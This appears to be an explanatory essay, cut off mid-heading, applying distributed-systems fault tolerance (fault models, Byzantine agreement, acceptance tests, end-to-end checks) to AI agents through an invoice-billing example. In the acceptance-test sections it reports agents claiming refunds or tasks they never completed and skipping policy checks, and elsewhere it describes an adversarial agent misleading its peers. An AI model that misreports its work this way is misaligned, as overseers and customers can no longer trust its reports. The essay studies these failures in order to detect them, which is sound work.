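# Fault-tolerance engineering from distributed systems applied to AI agents

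## Agents, distributed systems and the premises of fault tolerance

Fault-tolerance engineering aims to keep a service correct while some of its components are failing. It matters especially in distributed systems, where separate computers share a job by sending each other messages over a network. Computers crash, and messages arrive late, twice or never, yet a bank's customers still expect a transfer to go through exactly once. Engineers have developed practices for handling such failures over several decades. They retry requests that got no answer, limit how long they wait, keep spare copies of machines and data, save progress so that an interrupted job can resume, and agree in advance how much failure to allow in a service.

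AI agents put a new kind of component into such systems. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses the next action, usually a tool call, and reads the result. A tool call is a request to outside software, such as a search, a payment or a file edit. Much of what goes wrong with agents is familiar to distributed-systems engineers: dropped connections, overloaded services and programs that crash halfway through. But a language model can also return a wrong answer on time, in the right format and in fluent English, with nothing in it to reveal the error. Engineers developed the older practices mostly for other kinds of components, so the assumption behind each practice needs to be checked before it is applied to agents.

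### An agent that charges a customer

A firm might use an agent for billing, for example. Invoice 1047 is for $480, which is $400 for repairs plus $80 in tax. A clerk tells the agent to process it, which means reading the invoice, charging the customer's card and emailing a confirmation.

The language model on its own can do none of this, since it only takes in text and gives out text. The rest is the work of the harness, the ordinary code around the model that builds its prompts, executes its tool calls, and applies limits and retries. The harness first sends the model a prompt containing the clerk's instruction and a description of the available tools. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole thing back. The loop ends when a reply comes without a tool call. If the firm rents its model from a provider and reaches it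 over the internet, a run without mishaps looks like this:

| Step | What happens | Type of call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the instruction; the reply asks for invoice 1047 | Model call, over the network |
| 2 | The harness fetches the invoice from the document store | Tool call, over the network |
| 3 | The harness sends the invoice text; the reply asks for a $480 charge | Model call, over the network |
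| 4 | The harness sends the charge to the payment service and gets a receipt | Tool call, over the network |
| 5 | The harness sends the receipt; the reply contains a confirmation email | Model call, over the network |
| 6 | The harness passes the email to the mail service | Tool call, over the network |
| 7 | The harness reports that the email went out; the reply says the job is done | Model call, over the network |

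Any of the seven calls can fail because the request or the reply is lost. In *Durable AI Loops*, Ewen, van Dongen and Shilman (2025) argue that agents behave a lot like distributed systems, since "every tool call is a remote hop" and every retry risks doing the same work twice. They build and sell software that records each completed step so that an agent can resume where it left off, and the failures they describe are accordingly crashes and dropped connections. They don't cover the case where step 3 completes normally but the amount is wrong.

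That case comes from the way a model produces text. It writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Suppose that where the amount belongs in step 3, the model gives "480" a probability of 97% and "400", the figure before tax, 2%. About one run in fifty will then request a $400 charge. The request is well formed, the payment service returns a receipt, and the email thanks the customer for paying $400. Engineers call this a silent semantic failure. They can turn off the randomness so that the software always picks the most probable token, but this helps only when that token is correct. If a bad scan makes "400" the more probable reading, the agent will request the wrong amount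 every time it processes that scan.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a vocabulary for describing what went wrong in the $400 run, which specialists had been developing since 1980. It distinguishes failures, errors and faults, which people often confuse. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or at least the cause that investigators settle on.

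In the invoice run, the fault might be a smudge on the scan or an unlucky sample from the model. The error is the figure 400, stored in the harness's memory as the amount to charge. The failure comes at step 4, when the payment service charges the customer's card the wrong amount. Fault tolerance acts after the error occurs and before it causes a failure. If the harness checks the amount against the firm's own accounts before calling the payment service, the error still exists but never reaches the customer. Avižienis and colleagues describe fault tolerance as detecting errors and recovering from them.

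Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on which system one is describing. An outage at the payment company is a failure to its own engineers, but a fault to the firm running the agent.

Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. This is one of many kinds of failure in conventional software, but it matters more for agents because their specification is often a sentence or two of English. The instruction "Process invoice 1047" does not cover the case where the customer paid by bank transfer last week, so an agent that charges the customer's card anyway has followed the instruction and still failed.

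### Redundancy in time and in space

Nearly every technique engineers use against faults relies on redundancy, which means using more resources than the work strictly needs. The redundancy can be in time, by repeating the work, or in space, by having several components do it.

Repetition in time suits temporary faults. A receiver that detects a garbled message requests it again, and the second copy usually arrives intact. Similarly, the invoice agent could resend the charge when the payment service does not respond, or query the model a second time for the amount. Duplication in space suits components that fail permanently. The firm might keep an account with a second payment company, or give the invoice to three models and charge the amount that at least two return.

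These arrangements differ in whether they depend on detecting an error. A retry or a switch to a spare happens on demand, so the harness needs a signal that the first attempt went wrong. A vote among three models happens every time and needs no such signal. It hides one model's wrong answer even if the error goes unnoticed, provided the other two do not make the same mistake.

### From vacuum tubes to site reliability engineering

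The mathematician John von Neumann worked on the voting version first, at a time when computers ran on vacuum tubes. In lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, began with how errors pile up. Take a memory circuit that must keep repeating one signal and that misfires with probability ε in each cycle. If ρ₀ is the probability that it starts in the right state, the probability ρₛ that it is still right after s cycles obeys

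ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

With a misfire rate of 1% and a correct start, the circuit is right about 57% of the time after a hundred cycles, barely better than chance. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same input to several identical machines and accepting the majority's output. This keeps errors under control if the machines fail independently, but in the designs he considered practical to analyse, it required replacing each wire with a bundle of about 20,000. He also conceded that his constant error rate was unrealistic, since a real component may err more often on some inputs than on others. This is true of a language model reading invoices.

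By the 1980s commercial machines reached very high availability with two copies of each part, whereas von Neumann had needed 20,000. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, attributed the reduction to modularity. Engineers at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers where Gray worked, divided the machine into modules and built each one to work properly or stop. Gray called this "fail-fast", though the more common term is fail-stop. If a broken module always stops, its duplicate can take over at once. Gray's disc figures show how much this improves reliability. Manufacturers rated a single disc at somewhat over 10,000 hours between faults, while mirrored pairs in the field, with their controllers, averaged more than 5 million hours.

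Two copies of a component are enough to tolerate one failure only if the failed copy stops responding. If one of two discs stops, the system reads the other. But if two models read invoice 1047 and one returns $480 and the other $400, the system has no way to tell which reading to discard.

Gray's report was also a field study, and according to All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2017) it was long the only one on the reliability of production systems. It covered 166 failures over more than 1,300 system-years. After excluding early failures of new products and failures of unmirrored discs, Gray attributed 42% of the remainder to administration, such as maintenance and operator mistakes, 25% to software and only 18% to hardware, where redundancy had largely dealt with faults.

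Google began working on that part of the problem in 2003 with a team of seven software engineers, and their approach became known as site reliability engineering. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject, the team's founder argues that 100% is the wrong reliability target for nearly everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Users cannot tell 100% from 99.999% because their own laptops and home networks fail far more often than a service that is 99.999% reliable. The business therefore picks a lower target and uses the permitted shortfall, called the error budget, to release new features sooner.

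### How far the analogy holds

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for applying distributed-systems engineering to language models. It lists four properties that a team of agents shares with a network of computers. Each agent sees only its own context. Agents coordinate by sending messages. They work at the same time, so one may act on information that another has just changed. Any of them may stall or return something wrong.

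If the resemblance is real, old results should predict new behaviour, and Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether they do. They gave teams of one to five agents, all running on the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2), programming jobs of twenty subtasks each. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in parallel computing, puts the greatest possible speedup from s workers at

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

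where p is the share of the work that can proceed in parallel. With p at 0.9, five workers can go at most about 3.6 times as fast as one; with p at 0.2, about 1.2 times. The teams followed the pattern. They gained most on highly parallel jobs and almost nothing on jobs where each subtask waited for the last, though on the parallel jobs two of the three models fell well short of the limit.

Letting the agents divide the work among themselves caused the conflicts a database engineer would expect. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet. The median speedup was 0.88, which is slower than one agent alone, compared with 1.36 when the researchers assigned the subtasks beforehand. Median test failures rose from 4 to 19. However, as the theory also predicts, a slow agent delayed self-organising teams less, because other agents could pick up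 unfinished work.

This is good evidence that agents inherit the coordination problems of distributed systems. It is weaker evidence that fault-tolerance methods from distributed systems would work for agents, because Mieczkowski and colleagues did not test any and left redundancy, verification and consensus to future work. Every subtask in their set-up also came with a test file, so bad work showed up as a failed test, whereas the billing firm has no test file for invoice 1047.

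Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Agents exchange natural language, which is ambiguous, while computers in a distributed system follow fixed protocols. Models of distributed systems also often assume well-defined ways of failing, whereas a language model's failures can be "semantic and probabilistic". Mieczkowski and colleagues think these mismatches make the analogy more useful because they show where new theory is needed. That seems right for research, but an engineer who has to ship the billing agent needs to know which assumption each practice makes and whether it holds.

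### Five premises

A safeguard can work as designed and still fail to protect the system, because the faults that occur are not the ones its designers planned for. Avižienis and colleagues call this a lack of fault assumption coverage. It arises when failed components behave in unforeseen ways, or when components that designers assumed were independent fail together. Assuming the worst about every component adds redundancy and complexity, which can make the whole system less dependable. It is therefore useful to know which assumptions are being made, and common practices rely on five.

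1. Failures announce themselves: a component that goes wrong stops, returns an error or falls silent. The payment service does this when it rejects an expired card, but a model that mistakes the $400 subtotal for the total sends back a reply that looks like any other.

2. Duplicate components fail independently, so that a fault in one is unlikely to strike the others at the same moment. Three models reading the same smudged scan of invoice 1047 may all see $400.

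3. Repeating a step is safe. Fetching the invoice twice does no harm, while charging the card twice takes $960 from a customer who owed $480.

4. A healthy step takes a predictable time, so that a long silence means trouble. The model may need two seconds for a one-page invoice and several minutes for a forty-page one with disputed items, and be working normally in both cases.

5. Engineers can recognise correct results and count them. The firm can easily count the charges that went through this month, but to count the charges for the right amount, someone or something has to know what each customer owed.

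## Fault models: crashes, wrong values and silent semantic failures

The premise that failures are visible is an assumption about how components fail. Engineers state such assumptions in a fault model, which specifies how a component may misbehave and usually limits how many may do so at once. Schneider's 1990 paper *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* defined a system as t fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than t components become faulty during the period of interest. Many later authors write f instead of t. A system that tolerates two crashed machines may not tolerate a third crash, or a single machine that keeps running and returns wrong totals.

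A fault model describes faulty behaviour regardless of its cause, whereas the MAST taxonomy (Cemri et al., 2025) lists reasons why agents fail. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) summarises MAST as 14 failure modes in three categories: specification issues, misalignment between agents, and task verification. Cemri and colleagues built the taxonomy from more than 1,600 annotated runs of seven multi-agent frameworks.

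Suppose the clerk's instruction leaves open whether to include tax. This specification issue might lead one model to charge $400 and another to search for a tax rule until it runs out of time, and the harness needs a different defence in each case. Different causes can also produce the same fault. A $400 charge may come from a vague instruction, a smudged scan or an unlucky sample, and one check on the amount would stop it in all three cases. Engineers therefore use the fault model to decide what redundancy to build, though they still need to know the cause to repair the system.

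### From fail-stop to Byzantine faults

Fail-stop, which Tandem's engineers built into their modules, is the most convenient fault model. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, require a processor to halt before the effects of its internal failure become visible. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, adds that other processors can detect the halt and read the part of the halted processor's storage that survives. Real hardware only approximates this behaviour, and both papers discuss how to build the approximation.

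The other fault models allow worse behaviour. Lecture notes from UNSW distinguish a fail-stop server from a fail-silent one, whose clients do not know that it has halted. St. Olaf College's *Fault tolerance* has a separate class, "response failure", for a server that sends a wrong value. Applied to the billing agent, the classes look like this:

| Fault class | How the component misbehaves | Example with invoice 1047 |
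|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | It halts, and others can tell | The payment service is down and refuses connections |
| Fail-silent crash | It halts, and others cannot tell | The harness waits for a machine that has lost power |
| Omission | It skips a step or a message | The mail service accepts the email and never sends it |
| Timing | It acts outside the specified time | The receipt arrives after the harness has stopped waiting |
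| Wrong value | It replies on time with an incorrect result | The model requests a charge of $400 |
| Byzantine | It may do anything at all | An agent reports $480 to one colleague and $400 to another |

The last class takes its name from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, generals camped around a city must agree on a plan by messenger, and some of them are traitors. The story illustrates a kind of failure that engineers often overlooked, in which a broken component sends conflicting information to different parts of the system. This can happen without malice, since a faulty sensor that gives two computers different readings has the same effect as a lying general.

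The blog post *Failure modes in distributed systems* (2013) arranges fault classes as nested sets, with Byzantine faults outermost and fail-stop innermost. A design that tolerates an outer class also tolerates the classes inside it. Schneider therefore considers it prudent to assume Byzantine faults in life-critical systems, because any narrower assumption may be false, but thinks fail-stop is enough for most applications. The blog post treats every value failure as Byzantine, with no separate class for plain wrong values, and this difference in terminology explains part of the disagreement over how to classify language models.

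### How many replicas each fault model requires

The fault model determines how many copies of a component a system needs. Fail-stop components need the fewest. Schneider puts the number at f + 1 replicas to survive f failures, because a fail-stop replica never produces a wrong output, so one working replica is enough. Gray's mirrored discs are an example with f = 1.

The count rises to 2f + 1 when replicas must reach consensus, for example on which of two payments came first, over an asynchronous network, which has no upper limit on message delays. A silent replica may have crashed or may only be slow, so the group must be able to decide after hearing from n − f of its n members. Two sets of n − f members could make contradictory decisions unless they share a member. Any two such sets overlap if 2(n − f) > n, which means n must be at least 2f + 1. With five replicas and f = 2, any two sets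 of three share a member.

Tolerating f replicas that return wrong values also requires 2f + 1 replicas, but here the reason is that f + 1 correct answers outnumber f wrong ones. Schneider points out that a single voter counting these answers can itself fail. The remedy is to put the voter inside the client that will use the result. A broken client may misuse even a correct result, so a broken voter inside it makes matters no worse.

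Byzantine agreement is harder because the replicas must also agree on what each of them said. Lamport and colleagues reduce this to a commander who sends an order to lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent. Suppose there are two lieutenants, and either the commander or one of the lieutenants is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports receiving "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who receives "retreat" has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants obey different orders.

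Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the order it received to the other two, then follows the majority of the three reports. Tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. With unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant cannot misreport what the commander wrote, and Lamport and colleagues show that the problem is then solvable for any number of traitors.

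| Situation | Replicas needed for f faults | If f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop replicas, any answer accepted | f + 1 | 3 |
| Crashes, asynchronous consensus | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Wrong values, trusted voter | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Byzantine agreement without signatures | 3f + 1 | 7 |

### Gray failure

These classes describe what a component does, but recovery also depends on what detects the fault. Drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, Huang, Guo and colleagues argue in *Gray Failure* (2017) that most cloud incidents come from faults too subtle to detect quickly. They define gray failure as a condition in which a system appears unhealthy to at least one application using it but healthy to the system's own observer.

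In one kind of incident, a driver bug cut off a virtual machine's network connection. The software responsible for restarting broken machines did not detect the failure, because it received the machine's heartbeats (regular "still running" messages) through a separate local channel. The failure went unaddressed until a customer complained.

Recovery designed for fail-stop components can make a gray failure worse. An Azure storage server was running out of space, and a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned data to servers. The manager kept sending data, so the server crashed, rebooted and crashed again. Eventually a failure detector removed it from service, which put more load on the remaining servers. Some of them failed in the same way, and the failure cascaded.

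Redundancy can also spread the damage. Suppose a request fans out to m back-end servers and each message crosses one of n core switches at random. The probability that the request touches a particular switch is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ.

A request that contacts 20 back-end servers through four switches has a 99.7% chance of passing through any given switch, so a single switch that silently drops packets can delay nearly every request. If the switch had crashed, the network would have routed around it. Adding switches raises the chance that at least one of them is silently dropping packets.

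The $400 charge resembles a gray failure, since the harness records a successful run while the firm loses $80. However, Huang and colleagues assume that some application notices the problem. If neither the application nor the observer notices it, their scheme counts no failure. A customer undercharged by $80 may never complain, and the firm may not find out until someone reconciles the accounts.

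### Is a hallucinating model crashed or Byzantine?

A model hallucinates when it produces a fluent statement that is false. Depending on which fault class a firm assigns to hallucination, it would need either five or seven models to tolerate two faulty ones.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software vendor Lyzr that splits a job into small steps, gives each step to several models and takes the most common answer. The paper uses the fault model that requires fewer machines, treating model errors as crash faults because they are "incorrect but not adversarial". It cites Paxos and Raft, two standard consensus protocols that survive f crashes with 2f + 1 machines.

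Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) classify hallucination as a Byzantine fault in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*. They divide Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the protocol but give incorrect answers, and adversarial ones, which may do anything. They group the two because other agents cannot tell them apart.

The crash label does not fit hallucination, because a crashed component gives no answer and a hallucinating model gives a wrong one. Suppose five models read invoice 1047 and two are faulty. If those two have crashed, the harness gets three replies, all of $480, and can safely act on whichever arrives first. If they have hallucinated, it gets five replies, and the first may be an incorrect $400. Raft would not help, because one machine, the leader, proposes each entry and the others copy it without checking whether it is true. A leader that had misread the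 invoice would spread the $400 figure to every copy. The design of Patel and colleagues does not rely on the crash assumption, since it counts votes, which would be unnecessary if every answer that arrived were correct.

Their figure of 2f + 1 can still be right, because Schneider gives the same count for wrong values when the voter is trusted. The billing firm can meet those conditions by having the harness send every model the same prompt, keep the models from communicating with each other, and count the replies itself. No model can then report different amounts to different peers, the behaviour that the additional f replicas guard against.

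The harness also needs a way to determine which answers match. Schneider's replicas are deterministic, so correct ones return identical outputs. Agents are not deterministic. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran agents twice on the same tasks with no added faults, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Ordinary code can compare two dollar amounts, but two good confirmation emails may have almost no sentences in common. Patel and colleagues therefore group answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. This makes the voter less reliable, since the grouping can be wrong.

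The more serious condition is that f must have a limit. A vote among five models tolerates two wrong answers, but nothing guarantees that at most two will be wrong. Patel and colleagues assume that models err independently, that each is wrong less than half the time, and that wrong models rarely give the same wrong answer. If a smudge makes all five models read 400, the vote is unanimous but wrong.

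The Byzantine assumption is worth the overhead when agents exchange answers directly, because one agent can then mislead the others before any vote. Lee and colleagues tested groups of four agents running a strong model, two running a weaker one, and one adversary that always reported full confidence. They first used an earlier method that relies on each agent's reported confidence in its own answer. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% after discussion. On 100 mathematics problems, it fell from 81% to 50%.

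In Lee and colleagues' method, each agent scores its neighbours' answers, discards up to three of those it scores below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. This prevented most of the damage: the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82% on the commonsense questions and from 81% to 78% on the mathematics. The accompanying proof shows that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gave to a reliable agent's answer, but it doesn't show that the kept answers are correct. If the scoring model shares the misconception, an agent can keep the wrong answer and discard a right one.

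The 17% result depends on a deliberate adversary. A hallucinating model isn't trying to deceive, but when it states a wrong answer with complete confidence, it sends its peers much the same message as an adversary would. The wrong-value class fits better when a model reports only to a harness, because Byzantine protocols would add overhead for little benefit. The broader Byzantine class is appropriate when agents pass claims to each other, or when an attacker can plant instructions in the documents they read.

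### How often agents fail silently

The choice of fault model would matter less if most agent failures were crashes and timeouts. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common each type of failure was. Their test suite contains 12 multi-agent systems, but they analyzed failures in three, which answered the same questions using six of the smaller models from Google and OpenAI. One of the six, GPT-4o-mini, also judged whether the answers were correct and how they had failed.

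About 75% of the failures were silent. In 48% of all failures the answer was incomplete or too vague to use, and in 28% it contained a wrong fact or named the wrong thing. Another 16% were empty answers, which a harness can catch by checking whether the answer contains any text. Exceptions made up 6% and timeouts 2%, so a harness that reacts only to those two would have caught about one failure in twelve.

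These are shares of failures, so they do not show how often the systems failed. The models are also now old, and the boundary between silent and explicit failures is uncertain. When a system replied that its tools could not answer the question, one judge model classified the reply as an empty answer, which counts as explicit, and another classified it as a wrong fact, which counts as silent.

The fault class also varied with the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often returned nothing when it was uncertain, which is close to an omission fault and easy to detect. GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with the wrong facts. Switching a billing agent from one model to another may therefore change the kind of fault its harness has to handle, even if the error rate stays the same.

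### Failures that turn into plausible text

Wu studied silent failures over eight weeks in a single production system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and sent the results to its owner through messaging apps. Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green, despite 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks. Wu says the incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, although one of those described was a nine-hour outage. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the incidents.

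Many of these incidents were unrelated to model mistakes. In the 60-day failure, macOS was blocking a backup to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal.

The 13-hour incident began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software running the agent reserved that name for a health check, and the notes switched the check on. The model then answered every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another component stripped out before delivery. The owner received nothing for 13 hours, although each component worked as designed.

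Wu's term "fail-plausible" describes a system that turns an internal error into output that is coherent and fits the context but is false. In one incident, a malformed character in text the assistant had collected made a request to a model fail with the error message "HTTP Error 400". A logging mistake put this message where the next step expected data. The next model, which was meant to find themes across the day's material, received a batch of error messages and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The owner received this analysis in the usual digest.

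The request failed visibly, with a standard error code, but a later model turned that error into a silent semantic failure. Knowing how each component fails on its own is therefore not enough. Wu compares this with gray failure, where the observer gets no signal of trouble, and argues that fail-plausible output is worse because the observer gets a false signal of health. Wu's most important repair was a small change that sent diagnostic messages to a separate channel, where no model would read them as data.

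Only four of the 22 incidents in Wu's study were fail-plausible, so the study does not support Wu's claim that this is the dominant failure class in agent systems. In one of those four, an ordinary script produced the misleading text after a model call had failed. The largest class, with eight incidents, consisted of skipped operational steps and faulty diagnostic tools. All the incidents also came from one system and were classified by its operators, Wu and the AI model Claude. Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Every incident was silent because Wu selected for silent failures, and the 70% figure may reflect an unusually attentive owner. The study is good evidence that such failures happen and can last for weeks, but not good evidence of how common they are elsewhere.

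### Whether agents notice bad tool results

An agent reads every tool result, which gives it a chance to detect wrong values from the rest of the system. Kraishan tested whether agents do so in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. Some trials had no added fault. In the others, the test software introduced one fault partway through. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a corrupted result in the correct format, such as a number changed by 20% to 60%. Kraishan excluded trials in which the planned fault never occurred, leaving 1,694 for analysis.

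The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a corrupted value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the detections of corrupted values may have been false alarms. Detection rates for the three explicit faults were within a percentage point of each other, although the faults called for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result.

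A model judged from each agent's written reply whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human coder's in 86% of the trials that both assessed. An agent that distrusted a value without saying so would count as having missed it.

More deliberation did not help agents notice faults. Kraishan compared three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no more likely to reach the correct final state. For one pair of models, Kraishan also added a line to the prompt telling the agent to check each result against what it expected. The models detected corrupted values 60.6% of the time without the line and 59.6% with it.

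## Acceptance tests: detecting a wrong answer

Retries and spares help only if the system detects the failure, and Kraishan found that agents often overlook wrong values. The harness therefore needs to run an acceptance test, which checks an output before the system relies on it. If the test rejects the $400 request, the silent semantic failure becomes visible and the harness can apply the usual remedies.

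### Recovery blocks

The classic account of acceptance tests is Randell's *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1975, reprinted 1978). Randell wanted programs to survive mistakes in their own design as well as hardware malfunctions. A spare copy of a program doesn't help against a design mistake, because the copy contains the same mistake. Similarly, rerunning a model won't help if it misreads a smudged "480" on every attempt.

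Randell's solution was the recovery block, which Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, describes in detail for NASA. It combines an acceptance test with a primary program and one or more alternates that do the same job differently. For the billing agent, it might look like this:

```
ensure  amount = balance owed in the firm's accounts
by      model A reads the invoice
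else by model B reads the invoice
else    error
```

The system runs the primary program and then the test. If the output passes, the system ignores the alternates. If the output fails, or the primary crashes or exceeds its time limit, the system restores the state from before the attempt and runs the next alternate. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the program around it. The system can restore the state only while the effects remain inside the program, so the harness has to run the test before it sends the charge.

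The designer decides how strict to make the test, which does not have to prove that the output is correct. Melliar-Smith describes a sorting program whose test confirms that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed. The test does not check that they are the same numbers, because that would take more work, so a faulty program that turned 6, 1, 5 into 4, 4, 4 would pass.

Another disadvantage, according to Avižienis, is that engineers must write a separate acceptance test for each service, whereas a vote among several programs can use one generic rule for every job. The billing firm would need one test for amounts and another for confirmation emails.

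### How much a check helps

Suppose the agent gets 10% of amounts wrong. The check catches 80% of the wrong amounts but also rejects 5% of the right ones. For 1,000 invoices, the results are:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong amount | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 875 | 125 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 accepted amounts, 20 are wrong, or 2.3%. In general, if e is the agent's error rate, m the share of wrong answers that the check misses and r the share of right answers that it rejects, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

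em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − r)).

The harness could ask the model again about the 125 rejected invoices. If each new answer is independent of the last, 2.3% of the newly accepted answers will also be wrong. After three attempts, only about two invoices in 1,000 will lack an accepted amount, but the error rate among accepted amounts will still be 2.3%. For a given agent, only a better checker would lower this rate. Halving the share of wrong answers that the checker misses, from 20% to 10%, would reduce the error rate to 1.2%.

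Melliar-Smith reached the same conclusion about recovery blocks. If a program makes an error with small probability f and the test misses an error with probability g, the block delivers an undetected error with probability about fg, regardless of the number of alternates, as long as there are at least two. When blocks are deeply nested and each alternate contains M smaller blocks, the probability rises to about fg/(1 − gM). So if tests miss 20% of errors, they stop containing them once each step depends on five smaller steps (gM = 1), and errors accumulate with each added level.

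The 2.3% figure is too low if the errors come from the invoices themselves. Suppose the agent misreads the same 100 invoices on every attempt, and the checker, a language model, may give a different verdict each time. With unlimited attempts, all 100 wrong amounts eventually pass, and the error rate returns to 10%.

### Where the check belongs

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, consider how to copy a file from one computer to another without damage. The disk may misread the file, a program may garble it in memory, or the network may lose part of it. They propose checking the result instead of trying to make each step reliable. The receiving program reads the finished copy back from its disk and computes a checksum, a short number that almost certainly changes if the contents do. The transfer counts as complete only if this matches the checksum of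 the original. The program needs this check however reliable the network is, so there is little point in making the network perfect.

"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" gives the example of a network at M.I.T. that checked data on each hop between gateway computers but not while the data sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Programmers who assumed the network was reliable found errors in the source files for an operating system and had to correct them by hand from old listings.

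Something similar happens with agents. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several others. In 26 runs, a model provider's content filter had blocked a request and crashed the directing agent. In 25 of those, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced, so a check on the agents' replies would not have covered it.

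The billing firm should therefore check the amount just before the harness sends it to the payment service, as well as when the model first states it. The service's receipt can't replace this check. Saltzer and colleagues describe how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed the delivery of every message. Applications found this of little use because they needed to know whether the recipient had acted on the message. A payment receipt does confirm that the payment was made, but not that $400 was the right amount.

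Earlier checks can still save work. If a network drops one message in a hundred, a long file will almost never arrive intact, and checking each part avoids resending the whole file. Saltzer and colleagues treat such checks as a way to improve performance and rely on the final check for correctness.

### What each kind of check can establish

The table below ranks five kinds of check from the narrowest claim to the broadest.

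| Check | What a pass establishes | A wrong result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Format check | The output has the required fields and data types | A valid request to charge $400 |
| Executable test | The output has the properties written into the test | The "sorted" list 4, 4, 4 |
| Reading back the state of the world | The expected change took place | A correct $480 charge made without the required approval |
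| Second model as judge | A model found no serious fault in what it saw | A refund that the agent announced but never issued |
| Person | Someone looked at the work and accepted it | Code with a defect that the tests do not cover |

Checks lower in the table can cover more of what the clerk meant, but they are less reliable. A format check is almost never wrong about format, but Wang and colleagues found agents passing placeholders such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to tools that then reported success. The researchers prefer executable tests to model judges for any requirement that a test can cover.

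*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes false success, in which an agent reports completing a task that it did not complete. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the database contains no such refund. An acceptance test can detect this directly by reading back the actual state, in this case by querying the database for the refund. In recorded runs from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, false success made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks.

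However, the harness needs a record of what the database should contain. Benchmark designers write down the correct final state in advance, but a firm handling a new request usually has no such record. The final state also does not show how the agent reached it, a limitation that *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes in tests of agents that operate computers. Advani cites research by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations, such as skipped policy checks, in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of the benchmark counted as successes.

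People can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, including a mistake in the instruction itself, but they often don't. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch, and the participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

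Skill and effort both made a difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, although the longer time includes the repair. When a failed check exposed a defect, they readily identified it. Automated tests are therefore useful even when a person reviews everything, because they direct the reviewer to the fault.

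### How accurate model judges are

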